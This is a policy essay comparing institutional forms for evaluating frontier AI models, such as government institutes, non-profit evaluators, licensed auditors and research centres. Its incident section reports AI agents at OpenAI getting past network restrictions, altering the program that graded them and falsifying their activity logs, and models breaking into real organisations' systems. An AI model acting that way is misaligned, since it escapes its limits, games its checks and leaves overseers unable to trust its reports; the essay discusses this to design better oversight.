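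Polls about AI oversight may be out of date soon after they appear. RAND's survey and Fathom's published waves all came before officials halted most of CAISI's reports in June 2026. Such visible interference could lower trust in CAISI among people who follow AI policy, but it might have no effect on the many Americans who have never heard of CAISI. To measure the damage, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people about CAISI by name before and after the halt.

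Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. A federal evaluator therefore also cannot escape partisan distrust by leaning toward the other party. A board with members from both parties may be less likely to seem controlled by one of them, but people who distrust both could see it as a deal between politicians.

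Openness about methods could help a body of any form. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults what matters when they decide that information is factual. Seventy-one per cent said it was extremely or very important that the information come with an explanation of how it was gathered, and 63 per cent wanted more than one viewpoint. Only 21 per cent gave the same weight to whether they agreed with the information. People probably underrate their own bias, given how sharply KFF's respondents divided by party over the same officials. An evaluator that publishes its methods may still persuade the journalists and specialists who read them, and much of the public will hear about its findings from those readers.

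## Which form suits which task in evaluating frontier models?

An evaluator cannot always publish its methods. Testing whether a model can break encryption may require classified information, while checking whether a developer has kept its promises requires the company's own records. An institutional form that suits one task can be a poor choice for the other.

### When public bodies do the work themselves

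*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern in nine existing audit regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes cover fields including civil aircraft, medical software, nuclear plant cybersecurity and companies' annual accounts.

The researchers scored each field's "criticality" on four conditions: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how much harm a leak of the audit's information could do. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. Where criticality was low, as with radio devices, private auditors did most of the auditing and public bodies checked them.

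The study describes what governments do but does not measure how good the audits were. Aviation shows why this matters. Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved at every stage of aircraft audits. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the American regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Frontier AI's score is also open to disagreement. It could fall anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86 on a three-point scale that averaged criticality with other factors, such as public concern. Accounting scored 1.43, and nuclear cybersecurity scored highest of the nine at 2.66. The criteria are therefore more useful for sorting particular tasks than for choosing one form for the whole field.

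Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or their appointed specialists, to run tests that concern national security, require access to a model's internal workings or produce sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and most reviews of governance and security. By a rough estimate, the public body would still need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

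The scheme rates public bodies as the most independent auditors because they face public scrutiny and have no commercial tie to the company. The halt to CAISI's reports in 2026 exposed a large gap in the scheme by showing that a body can be independent of developers and still unable to publish.

### Tests that need classified knowledge

A private evaluator does not know which weaknesses in encryption the intelligence agencies have already found, so it cannot tell how much a model adds to what the agencies know. Leaks could also do great harm. By Stein and colleagues' criteria, a public body should do this evaluation.

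Events in late 2026 support that view. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISSI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. A non-profit that made the same discovery would still have had to take it to the government.

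Limiting who runs such tests also leaves fewer places from which a spy could steal a model with weakened or missing safeguards. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

However, the NSA has weaknesses as an evaluator. Its director helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. The agency also breaks codes, which gives it a reason to keep some discoveries secret. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

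Private organisations can still help to write the tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so CAISSI has reason to check the benchmark for gaps that might favour Meta.

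### Checks of a developer's safety claims

Private auditors are well suited to checking a developer's claims about its own practices, such as that it monitors its AI agents, protects its models from theft or stops a release when a test goes badly. They can check most of these claims with documents, interviews and some tests inside the company, and they seldom need classified information.

Who should choose the auditor depends on the claim being checked. Stein and colleagues would let a developer pick its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the procedure is standard. That might include checking whether the company kept the records it promised to keep, but not whether a model is trustworthy enough to work unsupervised, because no standard procedure exists for checking that. A public body or a pooled fund should appoint a specialist to check claims of that kind. Neither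 California nor Illinois requires this.

Security claims need more care when published. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that leading AI companies stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Customers and governments can use such a rating, but a list of the weaknesses behind it would mostly help attackers. The public learned the rating only because two unnamed people described it to a newspaper. An audit law could require companies to publish the level and keep the details private.

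### Investigations of incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got past network restrictions, altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a United Nations panel's account, note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the problem, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and later found a fourth.

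At both companies the evidence was in internal records, and for a time nobody there understood it. An outside investigator needs the power to preserve such records, demand them and protect employees who answer questions. Non-profits have none of these powers, so METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI to fill the gaps in its records.

A public body with legal powers is therefore the best form for this task, though Stein and colleagues did not study investigations separately. It should not be the body that tested the model before release, because the investigation may show that those tests were poor. In American aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and a different agency certifies aircraft. Specialists from METR or a similar group could join the investigators and use their legal powers.

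### Reports to the public

Stein and colleagues left publication out of their analysis, so their criteria do not directly show which form suits that task. Events in 2026 suggest that evaluators are better suited to it if no official can stop them from publishing. METR could publish when CAISI could not, but only about models that developers had agreed to show it.

A legislature could also host a body that reports to the public. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford students, compared several public forms for overseeing AI in policing and the courts. It found that GAO, which works for Congress, has real influence even though its recommendations are not binding, partly because agencies have to respond to them. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term.

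The students found that legislative agencies tend to give up speed for rigour. GAO would therefore be a poor choice for testing a model in the week before release. It could instead review, some months later, whether CAISSI and the NSA had tested models properly and whether officials had listened, a job that nobody outside the administration has at present.

### A serious danger five days before release

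Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five days. An evaluator discovers that the model can shut down a power grid's control systems with almost no human help. The evaluator wants the company to delay the release. If the company refuses, the evaluator wants the public to learn why a delay was needed.

If the evaluator is CAISSI, the developer can decline to supply the model. If it does supply the model, it cannot edit the finding, but it can complain to officials above the centre. Those officials can classify the report, forbid its publication or replace the centre's director. They can also put far more pressure on the developer to hold the model back than a private evaluator can.

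VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models, under arrangements "like a secret regulatory regime". The article names neither the models nor the people who described these decisions. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, so the administration must be relying on other powers or on persuasion. VandeHei admired the officials' handling of the encryption problem, and they may well have prevented harm. But an outsider would see only a late product, or nothing, and could not tell a sound decision from an overcautious one or from a favour to a rival.

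A non-profit such as METR would face pressure from the developer instead. The developer can refuse it more time, dispute the report's wording, mark the most important details as confidential and release the model on schedule. No official can dismiss the non-profit's director, and its donors are unlikely to react within five days. Its main worry is that the developer will never invite it back. An outsider might read a redacted report some weeks after the release.

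Under California's law, a licensed IVO would be in a weaker position because the developer also pays it. The law does not require the IVO to publish the result. If a developer advertised no assessment, an outsider could not tell from that alone whether it had withheld one or had never hired an IVO.

A special district could do better if its legislature had given it the power to demand models. The developer could not refuse, though it could ask a court to suspend the demand until after the release date. The district's board would normally have to announce a meeting, even if it discussed the finding in private. Outsiders, including hackers, would then know that something had alarmed the board.

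| Form | Who supplies the infrastructure | Pressure within the five days | Pressure afterwards | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (CAISSI) | The host supplies money and secure rooms; developers supply models | Officials can classify or withhold the report | Officials can replace the director or seek a smaller budget | An unexplained delay, or nothing |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors supply money; developers supply models and records | The developer can limit time and access, and redact details | The developer can stop inviting it; donors can stop giving | A redacted report, probably after release |
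| IVO under California's law | The developer supplies money and models | The developer can limit the contract and the evidence | The developer can hire another IVO; the state can suspend it | Possibly nothing |
| Special district with a right of access | Taxes or fees supply money; the law secures models | The developer can go to court; federal agencies can withhold help | The legislature can rewrite its charter | A meeting and a vote, with details withheld |

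The government has the best chance of stopping the release in time, but it is also best able to hide the reason. Budget cuts take too long to affect a five-day decision, but an evaluator that expects them may soften its report anyway. A rule could combine the strengths of two forms by requiring every evaluator, public or private, to report a serious danger at once to an authority that can delay a release. The evaluator would be free to publish a summary later, whatever the authority decides.

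### Safeguards that work in any form

A law can give a public body the protections described here, and a charter or contract can give a private body most of them.

Collin Burns moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to run CAISI, then lost the job after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A fixed term, with removal only for causes such as neglect or misconduct, would make such a post easier to fill and make it safer for the director to deliver bad news. It would also somewhat reduce accountability, because a mediocre director could stay for years. *Trump v. Slaughter* limits this protection at federal agencies, but a state body or a non-profit can still adopt it.

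A duty to publish by a deadline, with only secret details left out, would suit CAISI and other institutional forms. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for developers' decisions, under which officials may classify a record's contents but never its existence. In the power-grid case, the evaluator might have 30 days to announce that it had reported a serious danger, to whom, and whether the release went ahead. Attackers would learn from even a bare announcement that the model is worth their attention, and developers that share models voluntarily might stop doing so. The rule could allow extra time for repairs, provided that someone outside the evaluator's host had to approve the delay.

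Multi-year funding makes it harder to punish an oversight body for a single report. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied new technologies for legislators since 1972, closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it. The drawback is again accountability, because legislators would need longer to cut off a body that wasted its money. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public funds with industry fees, which would also prevent any single funder from closing the body quickly.

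Public bodies can demand information at any time in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, but in accounting they need grounds for suspicion. Requiring suspicion would work poorly for frontier models, because an evaluator may have no grounds for it until it has tested the model. But a right of access on demand would make developers' secrets harder to protect. If rich developers struggle to keep out foreign spies, a small evaluator will struggle more. The evaluator could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises, but the developer could then watch which tests the evaluator ran.

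Using more than one evaluator makes it harder to suppress a finding and easier to catch a mistake. It also takes time, and evaluators already have little of it. SecureBio, for example, had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. Two teams can work in parallel, but they may disagree, and a developer will naturally cite the milder report. The authority that receives both reports could be required to respond in writing to the more serious one.

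If every safeguard were required at once, an oversight body might never open. Astrachan and colleagues found that no public form did well on all their criteria, and that durable expert bodies were harder to create and could be slower to respond than advisory committees. In the power-grid case, a right of access and a duty to publish would make the most difference, because the body needs access to find the danger and must publish its findings for outsiders to judge the response. Fixed terms and steady funding matter mainly because they make people willing to use that access and publish what they find.

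### Federally funded research centres as assessors

A federally funded research and development centre is a laboratory that a university or non-profit runs under a long-term contract with a government agency. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department designate such centres as third-party assessors in the classified process that Executive Order 14409 created.

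The proposal would add an outside check on the NSA director's decisions, which now have none. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. An extra assessor would add time and expense, but according to the proposal this is manageable because the contracts already exist. A careful second opinion could still use up much of the 30 days for which developers may offer a model.

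These centres would be much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the same department would sponsor the assessor and contain the agency under review. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions and could overrule an assessor in secret. A related proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, praises such centres for both their alignment with government priorities and their objective analysis, but these qualities conflict when the analysis embarrasses the sponsor.

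The centres would make good second testers for classified work but would do little to reassure the public. It would help to use a research centre sponsored by the Energy Department, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, because the assessor would then sit outside the NSA's department, though still under the same president. It would also help to require the NSA to answer the assessor's report in writing and send both documents to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material.

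### A foundation that judges developers' answers

Rosenbacke and colleagues published a term sheet in October 2026 for a body at the opposite extreme, a small foundation with no official powers and no secrets of its own. It would ask developers who can stop a dangerous system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer would need to include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop the system. Someone would need to have used or independently tested that power, or the developer could admit that nobody had yet done either. The foundation would publish every answer with its judgement of that answer.

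The term sheet's only test of independence is who can remove members and who pays them. The foundation's five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from a pooled levy on participating developers and investors, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent. No developer or fund being judged could hold a seat.

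The test is quick, and it exposes CAISSI's main weakness, which is that officials can replace its director. But METR would score well on it, because the test doesn't cover who grants access or who controls publication.

The funding rule is also fragile. A 20 per cent cap requires at least five contributors. If five developers paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each pay 25 per cent, so the foundation would need investors as well. The term sheet does not state who would choose the first members or their successors. If existing members did so, the foundation would be hard to capture from outside but also hard to correct. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

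In the power-grid case, the foundation would not help before the release, because it would not test models and might never hear of the finding. A separate proposal by the same authors would place an independent supervisor inside each developer, with a contractual right to halt a release. Developers would pay for the supervisors through a pooled fund. The proposal says that a developer facing an expensive halt could withdraw from the contract, so a law would probably have to replace it eventually. It also notes that Switzerland's financial regulator had strong powers over the bank Credit Suisse but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

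The two proposals are not yet compatible. The supervisor could impose only a short emergency halt, and the independent body would decide whether to extend it. But the term sheet bars that body from evaluating models or inspecting their internal workings. It would have to decide whether to keep an expensive product off the market based only on what the supervisor and the developer told it, unless it could call on an evaluator that neither had chosen.
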